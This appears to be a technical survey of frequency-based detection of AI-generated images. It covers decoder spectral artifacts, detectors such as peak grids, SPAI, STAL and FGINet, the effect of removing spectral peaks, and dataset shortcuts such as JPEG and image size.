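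A developer can check that match by comparing the codes of real images with those the denoiser generates. In *SPAE*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found hardly any difference for an ordinary VAE. They also tested RAE, an autoencoder whose codes come from an image-recognition network and have many more values per position. RAE's generated codes had too little power at middle and high frequencies, so the decoder received codes unlike those it was trained on. Compressing the codes to 64 values per position narrowed the gap.

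### Does a better spectrum mean better images?

Narrowing that gap barely changed FID, the usual quality score, which went from 1.51 with RAE to 1.47 with SPAE. With guidance, which strengthens the influence of the requested category, it went from 1.13 to 1.12. Huang and colleagues report the best of three runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Adversarial training of pixel diffusion models gave a larger improvement. After DeCo's normal training, Lin and colleagues added a training signal from a discriminator. This more than doubled the power in its images above 0.25 cycles per pixel and brought the slope of their spectrum close to that of photographs. FID improved from 33.27 to 28.59.

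Matching the spectrum alone produced only about a fifth of that gain. Lin and colleagues sharpened images from the model without adversarial training until their spectrum matched the improved one, and the FID improved only to 32.3. A perceptual loss also added high-frequency power, but it reduced color and contrast, and the FID worsened to 34.1. A power spectrum contains no phase, so a developer can't tell from it whether new detail forms hair and fabric or is in the wrong places.

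The same training failed on latent diffusion models, where a fixed decoder limits the denoiser's control over fine detail. The exponent rose from 2.54 to 2.80 for SANA and from 2.72 to 2.86 for PixArt-α, moving further from the photographs' 2.19. So if the autoencoder already loses detail when it reconstructs photos, a developer should repair it before retraining the denoiser.

Quality scores can also miss faults, so a small change in FID doesn't prove that a spectral repair was useless. The network behind FID receives images at 299 pixels per side. Shrinking a 1,024-pixel image to that size removes everything above about 0.15 cycles per pixel, including most of the range where generators go wrong. Reconstruction scores can also move in opposite directions. With Skorokhodov's method, the FLUX autoencoder's pixel error fell slightly, but the FID of its reconstructions worsened from 0.18 to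 0.55. On TOPIQ, which rates single images without a reference, DeCo's images scored higher (0.77) than real photographs (0.57).

### What repairs do to forensic traces

None of these repairs is designed to remove upsampling peaks, and several probably leave them in place. Skorokhodov and colleagues froze the decoder's last layers during the extra training, so any peaks those layers create should remain. Ning and colleagues kept Stable Diffusion's original autoencoder architecture, including its upsampling. Both methods change the code's spectrum, which is separate from the finished image's spectrum.

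Adversarial training changes the image's spectrum directly and could make detectors that rely on missing detail less useful. But an image with a realistic radial spectrum can still have isolated peaks or directional errors. A discriminator can even add a checkerboard pattern, as Odena and colleagues found in GANs. After the most effective of the earlier GAN repairs, a simple classifier still recognised 1,024-pixel StyleGAN2 faces with 94% accuracy.

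Attribution may be easier to disrupt than detection. Replacing the decoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 was enough to make its images match version 2.1. A developer who retrains a decoder to improve its spectrum may therefore also change the fingerprint analysts use to recognise the model.

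## How do detectors use frequency information?

Frequency-based detectors differ in how much they learn, from a single threshold to millions of network weights. Detectors that learn little are easy to understand, but they respond only to the traces their designers expected. Those that learn more can pick up other traces, but which ones depends on their training images.

### Measuring peaks on a grid

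The peak detector that Mandelli and colleagues published in 2025 learns only its threshold. It works in four steps.

1. Apply an 11-by-11 filter with fixed weights, where $m$ and $n$ run from −5 to 5 and $\sigma=0.7$:

$$h(m,n)=-\frac{1}{\pi\sigma^4}\left[1-\frac{m^2+n^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]e^{-\frac{m^2+n^2}{2\sigma^2}}$$

The weights add up to almost zero, so smooth areas nearly vanish and fine detail remains.

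2. Take the Fourier transform of the result and keep the magnitudes $|R(k,l)|$.
3. Average the magnitudes over the set $G_P$ of points whose horizontal and vertical frequencies are both multiples of $1/P$, with $P=8$ or 16:

$$s_P=\frac{1}{|G_P|}\sum_{(k,l)\in G_P}|R(k,l)|$$

4. Call the image synthetic if $s_P$ is above a threshold that 5% of a separate set of real images exceed.

In a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, the grid for $P=8$ has 64 of the more than one million coefficients. Mandelli and colleagues tested both grids on 1,000 uncompressed images from each of eight generators.

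| Generator | Detected, multiples of 1/8 | Detected, multiples of 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Leonardo AI | 100% | 100% |
| Midjourney | 100% | 99.7% |
| DALL·E 3 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Flux.1 | 64.4% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 59.4% | 97.4% |
| SDXL | 53.6% | 33.4% |
| Starry AI | 30.4% | 23.3% |

The rates average about 76% for the coarser grid and 75% for the finer one. Two of the seven neural detectors in the same study did worse, although their thresholds weren't set for the same false alarm rate.

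The finer grid contains every point of the coarser one plus 192 more. The extra points help with Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has strong peaks there, but they only dilute the average for generators that don't. Flux.1's decoder enlarges its codes eightfold, so its peaks should fall on the coarser grid, yet the detector missed more than a third of Flux.1's images. Even when a peak's expected position is known, it may still be too weak to find in a single image.

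The score also doesn't compare the grid points with their neighbors, so a very grainy photograph could score high without having any peaks. The 5% false alarm rate therefore applies only to photographs like those used to set the threshold.

Mandelli and colleagues based their design on Synthbuster, a 2023 detector by Quentin Bammey that passes information about the peaks to a trained classifier. They left Synthbuster out of their comparison because it flagged too many real photographs.

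### Two numbers for the spectral tail

Dzanic and colleagues ignored peaks and summarized the end of the radial spectrum instead. Their 2019 detector converts an image to greyscale, averages the Fourier magnitudes over all directions and divides the curve by its value at zero frequency. It then fits a power law to the part above $r=0.75$:

$$c(r)\approx b_1\left(\frac{r}{0.75}\right)^{b_2}$$

$b_1$ is the level at the start of the tail, and $b_2$ describes how fast the curve falls. The detector treats each image as the point $(b_1,b_2)$, finds the five nearest training images, and gives the new image their majority label.

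Because the detector uses only two features, it needs few training examples. Dzanic and colleagues used 100 training images and 900 test images from most sources. On uncompressed 1,024-pixel faces, accuracy was 99.2% overall and 97.4% for PG-GAN, the hardest of the five generators. They had only eight training images and nine test images for VQ-VAE-2, another of the five. At 256 pixels, where most images were of cats, overall accuracy fell to 88.8%.

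Two features are also easy to fake. Dzanic and colleagues multiplied the high frequencies of a generated image by the ratio between a photograph's fitted curve and its own:

$$\frac{b_{1}^{\text{real}}}{b_{1}^{\text{fake}}}\left(\frac{r}{0.75}\right)^{b_{2}^{\text{real}}-b_{2}^{\text{fake}}}$$

They blended this factor in gradually to avoid visible artifacts. The altered image looked the same, but the classifier labeled it a photograph. Changing the generator can also defeat the classifier, as Chandrasegaran and colleagues showed by replacing the last upsampling step of their GANs.

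### Classifiers that use the whole spectrum

A designer can train a classifier on all the frequencies instead of choosing the important ones in advance. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer et al., 2020) tested this with ridge regression, a linear method that assigns one weight to each input value and penalizes large weights. Trained on raw pixels to separate FFHQ photographs from StyleGAN faces, the classifier was 75.8% accurate. After a discrete cosine transform (DCT) of the images, a linear classifier could separate the two sets completely.

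This gain must come from a nonlinear step, because each DCT coefficient is a weighted sum of pixels, so any linear rule for the coefficients is also a linear rule for the pixels. That step was probably taking the logarithm of each coefficient's magnitude, which Frank and colleagues used in their plots. A pattern's magnitude stays high whether its crests add to a given pixel or subtract from it, while in a linear rule for pixels those contributions cancel across images.

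To check that the classifier relied on upsampling artifacts, Frank and colleagues trained three versions of StyleGAN that differed only in their interpolation filters, with larger filters giving smoother spectra. They then trained a classifier on each version's images and mapped its weights to the corresponding frequencies. Classifiers trained on DCT spectra could also identify which GAN had made an image, more accurately than Yu and colleagues' network and with about 1.9% as many parameters.

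Zhang and colleagues had used a neural network for the same purpose in 2019. Its input is the logarithm of the Fourier magnitude in each color channel, scaled between −1 and 1. The network is a ResNet-34 pretrained to recognize objects in ImageNet photographs and then trained to label each spectrum as real or fake.

Their main idea was to train the classifier without any fakes from the GAN they wanted to detect. Their simulator, AutoGAN, learns to copy photographs by minimizing

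$$\log D(x)+\log\big(1-D(G(x))\big)+\lambda\,\|x-G(x)\|_1$$

over the generator $G$, while the discriminator $D$ tries to tell originals from copies. The last term keeps each copy close to its original. The two differ mainly in upsampling traces, so the classifier can't simply learn to tell horses from zebras.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CycleGAN, which translates between categories such as horses and zebras. In each round, they held out some categories for testing and trained on the rest.

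| Training fakes | Classifier uses pixels | Classifier uses spectra |
|---|---|---|
| Real CycleGAN output | 92.0% | 95.9% |
| AutoGAN copies | 78.7% | 97.2% |

The simulated fakes worked well only when the classifier used spectra. Zhang and colleagues explain that these fakes differ in visual quality from CycleGAN's images, which misleads a classifier that uses pixels.

The detector's accuracy also depended on which photographs AutoGAN copied. When it copied only pictures of apples, which had lost most of their fine detail to compression, accuracy averaged 57.9% across all the categories. With 4,000 varied photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, the average was 92.3%.

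The simulator also requires some knowledge of the generator. AutoGAN used the same architecture as CycleGAN, with two transposed convolutions. A classifier trained on AutoGAN's copies was 98.7% accurate on StarGAN, which has a similar generator, but only 50.0% on GauGAN, which has five nearest-neighbour upsampling layers. In another test, a classifier trained on CycleGAN images made with transposed convolution was 54.0% accurate on images made with nearest-neighbour upsampling. Training on both kinds raised this to 96.5%. The original classifier had therefore learned the trace of one upsampling method rather than a general sign of synthesis.

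Researchers still build classifiers that use only the spectrum. *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) describes one trained on 16,000 COCO photographs and 16,000 images from Midjourney v6, DALL·E 3 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Its accuracy was only 84.6%, even though the test images came from the same five generators. The best of three additions to the network raised accuracy to 85.5%, but some repeated runs differed by more than that. Even that version wrongly flagged about 11% of the photographs as AI-generated.

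These results probably understate how much the spectrum can reveal, because Roy and Minu first shrank every image to 224 pixels. Shrinking a 1,024-pixel image that much removes nearly all of its possible decoder peaks.

### SPAI: learning the spectrum of photographs

A classifier trained on fakes may learn traces that the next generator doesn't leave. *Any-Resolution AI-Generated Image Detection by Spectral Learning* (Karageorgiou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) presents SPAI, a detector that starts instead from a network that has learned how the frequencies in real photographs relate to each other.

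An earlier team trained that network, a transformer, to fill in missing frequencies in the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. They split each photograph's spectrum at a radius of 16 cycles per image. In a 224-pixel picture, the low-frequency part contains patterns that repeat over more than 14 pixels, and the high-frequency part contains all finer ones. The network receives one part at random and learns to rebuild the whole image. To do this well, it has to learn what fine texture usually accompanies a given coarse structure, and vice versa.

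Karageorgiou and colleagues keep this network's weights fixed and use it as follows.

1. Cut the image into patches of 224 by 224 pixels, without shrinking it.
2. Make a low-frequency and a high-frequency version of each patch, and run both through the network along with the original.
3. Compare the network's internal features for each pair of versions. At each of its 12 layers, the network describes every 16-by-16-pixel square with a list of numbers. After a trainable conversion, SPAI computes the cosine similarity between two such lists $a$ and $b$:

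$$\lambda(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

4. Take the mean and standard deviation of the similarities over all the squares. Three pairs, two statistics and 12 layers give 72 numbers per patch.
5. Add 1,024 numbers that summarize the original patch. A plain sky has little fine detail, so its similarities mean something different from those of a tree.
6. Combine the patches, giving more weight to informative ones, and pass the result to a small classifier.

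SPAI detects generated images by comparing the features of the three versions, without rebuilding the image. These features should be more similar for a photograph than for a generated image, because a photograph's coarse and fine patterns fit together in the way the network has learned.

The transformer learned from photographs alone, but Karageorgiou and colleagues trained the remaining parts, including the final classifier, on 180,000 real images and 180,000 fakes from a single latent diffusion model.

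SPAI was tested on 13 other sets of generated images and five collections of photographs. The table compares its AUC with that of RINE, the best of 12 existing detectors. RINE uses features from CLIP, a large network trained to match images with text.

| Generator | SPAI | RINE |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 0.902 | 0.956 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
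| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.965 | 0.966 |
| SDXL | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.759 | 0.391 |
| Flux | 0.830 | 0.930 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.911 | 0.930 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.902 | 0.418 |
| GigaGAN | 0.854 | 0.929 |
| Midjourney v5 | 0.945 | 0.964 |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 0.840 | 0.812 |
| Firefly | 0.960 | 0.829 |
| Average | 0.910 | 0.855 |

SPAI's higher average comes from two generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL·E 3. RINE's AUC was below 0.5 on both, so it tended to rate their fakes as more real than the photographs. On the other 11 generators, RINE averaged 0.937 and SPAI 0.925. SPAI didn't fail this badly on any generator, which is valuable to a user who doesn't know which one made an image. The classifier by Frank and colleagues, designed for GANs, averaged only 0.571 on the same images.

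Karageorgiou and colleagues also replaced parts of SPAI and retrained it. With CLIP in place of the spectral network, the average AUC was 0.876, and with DINOv2, another general-purpose vision network, it was 0.875. The spectral network, which learned to fill in frequencies, scored about 0.035 higher than either, even though it was trained on far fewer images. Removing the similarities lowered the AUC to 0.710.

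SPAI's AUC of 0.910 may be somewhat too high, because Karageorgiou and colleagues compared settings on the same 13 generators. Doubling the learning rate reduced the AUC to 0.841, and moving the split from 16 to 24 cycles reduced it to 0.831. Both drops are larger than SPAI's lead over RINE. The split at 16 can be justified independently of these results, since the network was trained with it, but the learning rate has no such justification.

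### STAL: using the spectrum only during training

A detector that takes a spectrum as input can fail when compression or resizing changes that spectrum. In 2026, Li and colleagues, who described the rise at the end of the spectrum, proposed Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning (STAL) to avoid this problem. During training, a second network that analyzes spectra guides the detector, but the finished detector takes only pixels as input.

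The detector is DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, with a few added weights that adapt it to the task. The guiding network, called the teacher, has two parts. One measures the shape of the radial spectrum from 0.7 to 1 on the normalized frequency scale, where the rise occurs. The other summarizes the whole radial spectrum and DCT statistics from small areas of the image. Their outputs combine into a target vector $t$.

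Training adds a term that pulls the detector's own description of the image, $p$, toward the teacher's:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\tfrac12\sum_{c\in\{\text{real},\,\text{fake}\}}\mathbb E_c\big[1-\cos(p,t)\big]$$

This term adjusts the detector but not the teacher, which learns from the correct labels. The detector has to find features in the pixels that correspond to the spectral evidence. The teacher's influence is strongest early in training, starts to fade 15% of the way through and ends at 45%, after which Li and colleagues discard the teacher.

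The training images are COCO photographs and copies of them reconstructed by an autoencoder. The detector receives copies altered to match the originals more closely, following an existing method called DDA. The teacher receives versions that haven't undergone processing that would distort the tail.

Li and colleagues tested on nine public collections and report balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on real and generated images.

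| Use of the spectrum | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.2% |
| During training and detection | 96.0% |
| During training only (STAL) | 97.0% |

Averaging the results for the individual collections gives 94.8% for the version without spectra, so STAL's gain may be closer to 2.3 percentage points than 2.8. About half of the gain comes from ForenSynths, a collection of images from 13 GANs, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to 94.7%. On EvalGEN, which contains images from recent diffusion and autoregressive models, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The spectral teacher therefore helped most with older generators, partly because the detector was already close to perfect on many newer ones.

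Most of the benefit came from the very end of the spectrum. Giving the teacher's tail component only the range from 0.9 to 1 produced a gain of 2.1 points, compared with 0.3 points for the range from 0.6 to 0.9. This supports the claim that the rise is a useful cue, whatever its cause.

### Adding frequencies to a pretrained vision model

Other recent detectors keep a frequency branch and combine it with a pretrained vision model. *Frequency-Aware Semantic Fusion with Gated Injection for AI-generated Image Detection* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with this approach. A network can rely on "frequency shortcuts", easily spotted traces that are specific to the generators in its training set. Frequency features can also disrupt what the vision model has already learned.

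Their detector, FGINet, first splits the image with a Haar wavelet transform, which adds and subtracts neighbouring pixels. For a block with pixels $a,b$ in the top row and $c,d$ in the bottom row, the three high-frequency values are proportional to

$$a+b-c-d,\qquad a-b+c-d,\qquad a-b-c+d$$

FGINet uses three combinations of four pixels, which respond to changes from top to bottom, changes from left to right, and checkerboards. It discards the fourth combination, the sum of all four pixels, because the vision model already covers coarse structure.

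To discourage shortcuts, training blanks out a random 40% of the squares in each of the three high-frequency maps, choosing different squares for each map. Because any one trace may be missing, the network has to learn several. Zhou and colleagues found that this masking slightly lowered performance on generators in the training set but improved it on new ones, as one would expect if the network had been using shortcuts.

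A small network then condenses the maps into one vector $T$. FGINet adds this vector to the summary of the image, $u^{(l)}$, that DINOv3 passes on after each layer $l$:

$$\hat u^{(l)}=u^{(l)}+\alpha^{(l)}T$$

The gate $\alpha^{(l)}$ is a learned number that starts at 0.01, so the frequency branch has little effect at first. After training, the gates were high in the early and middle layers and low in the deepest ones.

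Zhou and colleagues trained FGINet on ImageNet photographs and images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared versions of the model on Chameleon, a collection of social media images chosen because people often misjudge them.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 without frequencies | 81.8% |
| Masked frequency branch, no gated layers | 83.1% |
| Gated layers, no masking | 88.8% |
| Masking and gated layers | 90.6% |
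| Both, with a stricter training loss | 92.5% |
| As above, but without the gates | 68.9% |

Masking added only 1.3 to 1.8 points, so how the features were combined mattered more than the shortcuts. Adding the frequency vector at every layer without gates gave worse results than using no frequency information.

Detectors can reach similar results without a frequency branch. FGINet and STAL both have a balanced accuracy of about 92% on Chameleon, but the version of STAL without any spectral teacher also scored 92.1%. That version used a larger version of DINOv3 and more closely matched training pairs, which apparently helped as much as FGINet's frequency branch. FGINet resizes its test images to roughly 224 pixels, so its wavelets never receive the original high frequencies of large pictures.

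*S2F-Net* (Hu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid shortcuts in another way. It cuts the image into patches, sorts them by how much neighbouring pixels differ, and assembles one picture from the most textured patches and another from the smoothest. This destroys most of the image's content. The detector then learns which frequency bands to emphasize in each picture. It reached 90.5% accuracy on a benchmark of 17 generators, on which STAL scored 96.9%.

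The pretrained model also affects how well a frequency method works. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector that perturbs an image's frequencies and needs no training on fakes. It performed much better with CLIP than with DINOv2 or DINOv3, likely because DINO's training makes it insensitive to small local changes. FGINet and STAL adapt DINOv3 to the task, which may restore some of that sensitivity.

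### Modelling fakes or modelling photographs

Detectors that model fakes and those that model photographs make different assumptions about future images. In terms of probability, a classifier trained on both kinds of image estimates a ratio, while a detector trained only on photographs estimates how unusual an image is:

$$\frac{p_{\text{fake}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)}>\tau\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_{\text{real}}(x)<\tau'$$

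If both probabilities are known exactly, the ratio test detects at least as many fakes as any other test with the same false alarm rate. But $p_{\text{fake}}$ changes with every new generator. A classifier relies on future fakes sharing traces with those in its training set, which is why Zhang and colleagues' classifier failed on GauGAN.

A detector that models only photographs needs no examples of fakes, but it can miss fakes that closely resemble typical photographs. Suppose the level of fine detail in photographs follows a bell curve, and a generator always produces almost exactly the average level. The detector would rate its images as more typical than most photographs. The ratio of how common that level is among fakes to how common it is among photographs would still reveal them, because the fakes are concentrated in a range that contains only a small share of photographs.

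A detector that models real photographs also needs a collection that covers their variety. Karageorgiou and colleagues argue that the spectra of real images are a stable reference because they change only with long-term advances in technology. But the exponent $\alpha$ ranges from about 2 for landscapes to 3.5 for some portraits, and every resizing method or phone camera can alter it further. A photograph processed in a way the collection doesn't cover may therefore look as unusual as a fake.

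Most designs mix the two approaches. The peak detector uses only photographs to set its threshold, but its grid is based on how generators upsample. SPAI models photographs with one network and then learns from fakes how to interpret the result.

STAL trains on reconstructed photos, on the assumption that traces left by one autoencoder will help to identify images from other generators. Detectors specialized in this way can fail on those other generators. In tests by Li and colleagues, AlignedForensics, which was designed for latent diffusion images, had a balanced accuracy of 99.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 52.4% on ADM, which works directly on pixels and has no autoencoder decoder. STAL scored 97.3% on ADM, and 97.0% without its spectral teacher. A detector trained on reconstructions can therefore recognise images that no autoencoder produced, though in this case the spectral teacher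 contributed almost nothing to that ability.

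## Do trained detectors really rely on frequency artifacts?

A neural network trained to detect generated images may rely on different traces from the ones its designers had in mind. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, peaks in the averaged spectrum show that the images contain an artifact, and the peak detector shows that these peaks are enough to identify nearly all of the model's images. Another detector may still ignore the peaks because it has learned an easier cue. To test whether it uses them, researchers have to alter the peaks and see how the detector's output changes.

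### Removing the peaks

In 2025, Mandelli and colleagues ran this test on seven published neural detectors and their own peak detector, using the uncompressed images from eight generators described earlier. They took each image's Fourier transform, set the coefficients at multiples of 1/8 cycle per pixel to zero, except the zero-frequency coefficient, and converted the result back to pixels. Deleting only the exact grid points left some of the peaks' power behind, so they also cleared a small disc around each point, which made 63 holes in the spectrum. A second version used multiples of 1/16, which made 255 holes.

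The table gives the average detection rate before removal and the relative change afterward, so a fall from 90% to 45% would count as −50%. For the neural detectors, the changes cover only generators whose images they detected at least 70% of the time before removal.

| Detector | Detected before | Change, multiples of 1/8 | Change, multiples of 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandelli and colleagues' 2024 detector | 99.8% | −1% | −6% |
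| De-Fake | 92.2% | −2% | −9% |
| B-Free | 89.0% | −11% | −26% |
| Corvi2023 | 84.6% | −45% | −51% |
| RINE | 81.2% | +2% | 0% |
| CoDE | 62.3% | not judged | not judged |
| Cozzolino's CLIP detector | 20.8% | not judged | not judged |
| Peak detector, multiples of 1/8 | 75.8% | −83% | −83% |
| Peak detector, multiples of 1/16 | 75.0% | −69% | −97% |

Corvi2023 lost about half its detections on average, but the losses varied widely between generators. It lost 80% to 98% of its detections on Flux.1, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3.5, at most 10% on DALL·E 3 and Starry AI, and none on Leonardo AI. The detector apparently depends on peaks for some generators and on other traces for the rest. With the finer grid, B-Free lost 83% of its detections on Flux.1 and none on DALL·E 3.

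Mandelli and colleagues suggest that the other detectors don't rely on peaks because of how they were trained. Developers often compress training images at random to make a detector robust. JPEG compression adds its own 8-pixel grid to both real and generated images, so peaks at those frequencies don't reliably distinguish the two.

Removing spectral peaks is a limited test of whether a detector relies on frequency artifacts. Peaks are only one frequency trace, and the altered images may still lack fine detail or have an abnormal spectral tail. A detector could also use peaks together with a second cue that is sufficient alone, so removing the peaks would not change its detection rate. Finally, the detection rate depends only on whether each score crosses a threshold, so scores that start far above it can fall substantially without changing any decision.

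The holes left by removing the peaks may themselves affect detectors. On reconstructed photos, removing the peaks increased B-Free's detections by 30% with the coarser grid and 43% with the finer one, and RINE's by 34% and 17%. Removing a sign of synthesis shouldn't make a picture look more synthetic, so these detectors were probably reacting to the holes. The experiment had no control with equally large holes at other frequencies, so it doesn't show how much the holes also contributed to the drops in detection in other cases.

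### Removing the finest detail

In a similar test of the highest frequencies, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) ran SAFE, a frequency-based detector, on photographs reconstructed by Stable Diffusion's autoencoders (*Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*). SAFE flagged 93% of them. Erasing only the highest DCT frequencies reduced that rate sharply. SAFE flagged only 0.5% of a set of reconstructions whose highest frequencies had been restored from the original photographs.

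So SAFE does seem to depend on a frequency trace, but that trace may not distinguish generators from cameras. In this comparison, the reconstructions had more power at the highest frequencies than the photographs did. Chen and colleagues think JPEG compression had removed fine detail from the photographs and the decoder had restored some of it. In other measurements, decoders lost detail overall, though power rose at the very end of the spectrum. The direction of the difference therefore depends on which frequencies are measured and how heavily the photographs were compressed. A detector that treats abundant fine detail as a sign of synthesis may be detecting a lack of compression.

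### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a difference between a dataset's real and generated images that is unrelated to how a generator works. File format is the best-documented example. GenImage, a widely used benchmark, takes its photographs from ImageNet, where most are JPEGs of quality 96. Its generated images are PNGs, which have had no lossy compression.

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss et al., 2024) reports that detectors trained on GenImage called many more generated test images real after the images were compressed, even at quality 95. To check whether this was only because compression had destroyed the generators' traces, the study also tested uncompressed photographs from FFHQ, which contain no such traces, before and after compressing them. A detector trained on Midjourney images had learned to treat compression as evidence that an image is real. It recognised 80.5%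 of the original photographs as real, compared with 94.8% after compression at quality 95, 98.9% at quality 90 and 100% at quality 60.

This shortcut is easy to mistake for a generator artifact because JPEG weakens fine detail and adds a regular grid. A classifier given only the spectrum could learn the shortcut at least as easily as one given pixels.

Detectors can also use image size to tell generated images from photographs. GenImage's generators produce square images 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels wide, while its photographs vary in size. The detectors resize every image to 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on the amount of resizing. A detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images recognised most photographs but did badly on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

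Grommelt and colleagues then removed both differences. They trained only on images with a JPEG quality of 96 and matched the sizes of the photographs and generated images. They also used the same number of each for every ImageNet category. This left less than a quarter of the training data, yet average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. The shortcuts had made it harder for the detectors to learn traces that generators share.

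Corvi2023, the detector most affected by peak removal, also learned a resizing shortcut. Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, traced it to the training procedure. All the generated training images were 256 pixels wide, while many of the photographs were larger. Training took a random crop from each image and resized it to 256 pixels, which enlarged the crops from generated images but often shrank those from photographs. In tests, Corvi2023 was much less likely to classify a Stable Diffusion image as fake after it was shrunk, and more likely to classify a photograph as fake after it was enlarged.

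An image's content can also mislead a detector. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) tested existing detectors on images that one generator had made to match photographs from two collections. The same detector could score most of the generated images as real when they matched one collection and as fake when they matched the other.

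Benchmarks made from web images can also have size biases. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) found that all 14,863 real images in Chameleon are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A rule that checks only width would make one mistake in about 26,000 images. A detector that resizes its input could pick up this difference, though that doesn't prove that detectors tested on Chameleon, such as FGINet and STAL, benefited from it.

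### Pairing each photograph with its own copy

One remedy is to make the generated training images from the real photographs. Rajan and colleagues passed 179,257 photographs through a latent diffusion model's autoencoder and trained a network to distinguish the originals from the reconstructions. The two images in each pair have the same subject, size and shape, so the trace left by the decoder is almost the only difference between them. A stricter version also puts both images in the same training batch and crops them identically.

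Rajan and colleagues used the same network and training recipe as Corvi2023, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of the training data. On images from Playground, a latent diffusion model, detection rose from 82.1% to 94.9%, or to 99.5% with the stricter pairing. After random compression, blurring, resizing and color changes, Corvi2023 caught 24% of the Playground images, while the detector trained with the stricter pairing caught 76%.

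Rajan and colleagues trained a detector without photographs, using 100,000 abstract pictures and their reconstructions. The pictures were drawn by shaders, small programs that compute the color of each pixel without a neural network. The detector can't have learned what real scenes look like from these pictures, so it must have relied on traces of processing. It detected more than 95% of the unprocessed images from each of six groups of generators, but correctly identified only about 84% of real images, compared with nearly 100% for the detectors trained on photographs.

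Pairing doesn't remove every shortcut, because a reconstruction may not retain all the marks of the original file. Some of the photographs had been stored as WebP, and their reconstructions didn't fully reproduce the compression traces. The detector therefore learned to associate WebP with real images, and its scores for Stable Diffusion images fell steeply as WebP compression increased. The shader-trained detector was much less affected.

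B-Free, a detector by Guillaro and colleagues, trains on copies that have also been through the diffusion process. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1's inpainting model a photograph and an empty mask, so it regenerated the picture without changing its content. They also replaced objects in the photographs, keeping versions with the decoded background and versions with the original background restored. The resulting training set contained 51,517 photographs and 309,102 generated images.

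They compared several ways of making the training fakes, testing each on seven generators and on images from three social networks.

| Generated images used in training | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New images based on the photographs' descriptions | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Autoencoder reconstructions | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Reconstructions plus replaced objects | 0.955 | 83.9% |
| Copies regenerated by diffusion | 0.947 | 81.4% |
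| Regenerated copies plus replaced objects | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| As above, with more varied objects and stronger augmentation | 0.993 | 96.4% |

Switching from description-based images to reconstructions raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points but barely changed the AUC. The detector already ranked generated images above real ones fairly well, but its scores were poorly placed relative to the fixed threshold, and the switch mostly corrected that. Adding the diffusion process helped little on its own but a lot when combined with replaced objects. Judging by the spectra, one reason may be that regenerated copies also differed from the photographs at low frequencies, which gave the detector a wider range of evidence.

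Dual Data Alignment (DDA), the method of Chen and colleagues, tackles the remaining difference in fine detail:

1. Reconstruct the photograph with an autoencoder.
2. Replace the reconstruction's highest DCT frequencies with those of the photograph.
3. Blend the result with the photograph, using a random proportion $r$:

$$x_{\text{mix}}=r\,x_{\text{real}}+(1-r)\,x_{\text{syn}}$$

A detector can improve when its designers deliberately hide a frequency difference from it during training. Compared with training on plain reconstructions, doing this raised balanced accuracy from 86.2% to 95.5% on GenImage, from 85.2% to 94.6% on Synthbuster's collection of nine generators, and from 62.8% to 74.3% on Chameleon.

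The replaced band may also contain a real trace of the decoder. That would explain why STAL's detector, trained on DDA images, improves with a spectral teacher that uses the unaltered tail. DDA would then remove both the trace and the differences in file history, while STAL is designed to recover only the trace.

### Recognising the decoder instead of the content

When everything else is matched, a detector trained on reconstructions learns the artifacts of the autoencoder that produced them. In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a detector trained on reconstructions from Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder with one trained on reconstructions from SRGAN, a GAN that restores detail to degraded images. The first did better on diffusion images, and the second did better on GAN images.

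Mixing the two sets didn't reliably combine their strengths. Li and colleagues blame conflicting training signals, but their measurements suggest the signals were mostly unrelated. The cosine similarity between the two gradients averaged 0.015 and was negative in only 14 of 50 batches. To solve the problem, they train one detector on each kind of copy, freeze both, and then train a small network to combine them.

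The decoder's trace can be remarkably specific. Pandey measured it without training a detector, using the fact that an image from a latent diffusion model has already passed through the decoder once. A second pass through the same autoencoder $R$ should therefore change it very little:

$$s(x)=-\log\Big[1-\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(R(x))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the representation of an image in a middle layer of DINOv3, and a higher score means the image changed less. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected 94% to 100% of the images from four Stable Diffusion models when it used those models' exact decoders, but only 7% to 42% when it used nearly identical versions.

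Trained detectors are less narrow but have similar limits. Rajan and colleagues' detectors caught over 99% of images from Kandinsky, whose decoder has a different design. On FLUX.1, which has larger codes, even the stricter version caught only 26% of images, and Corvi2023 caught 3%.

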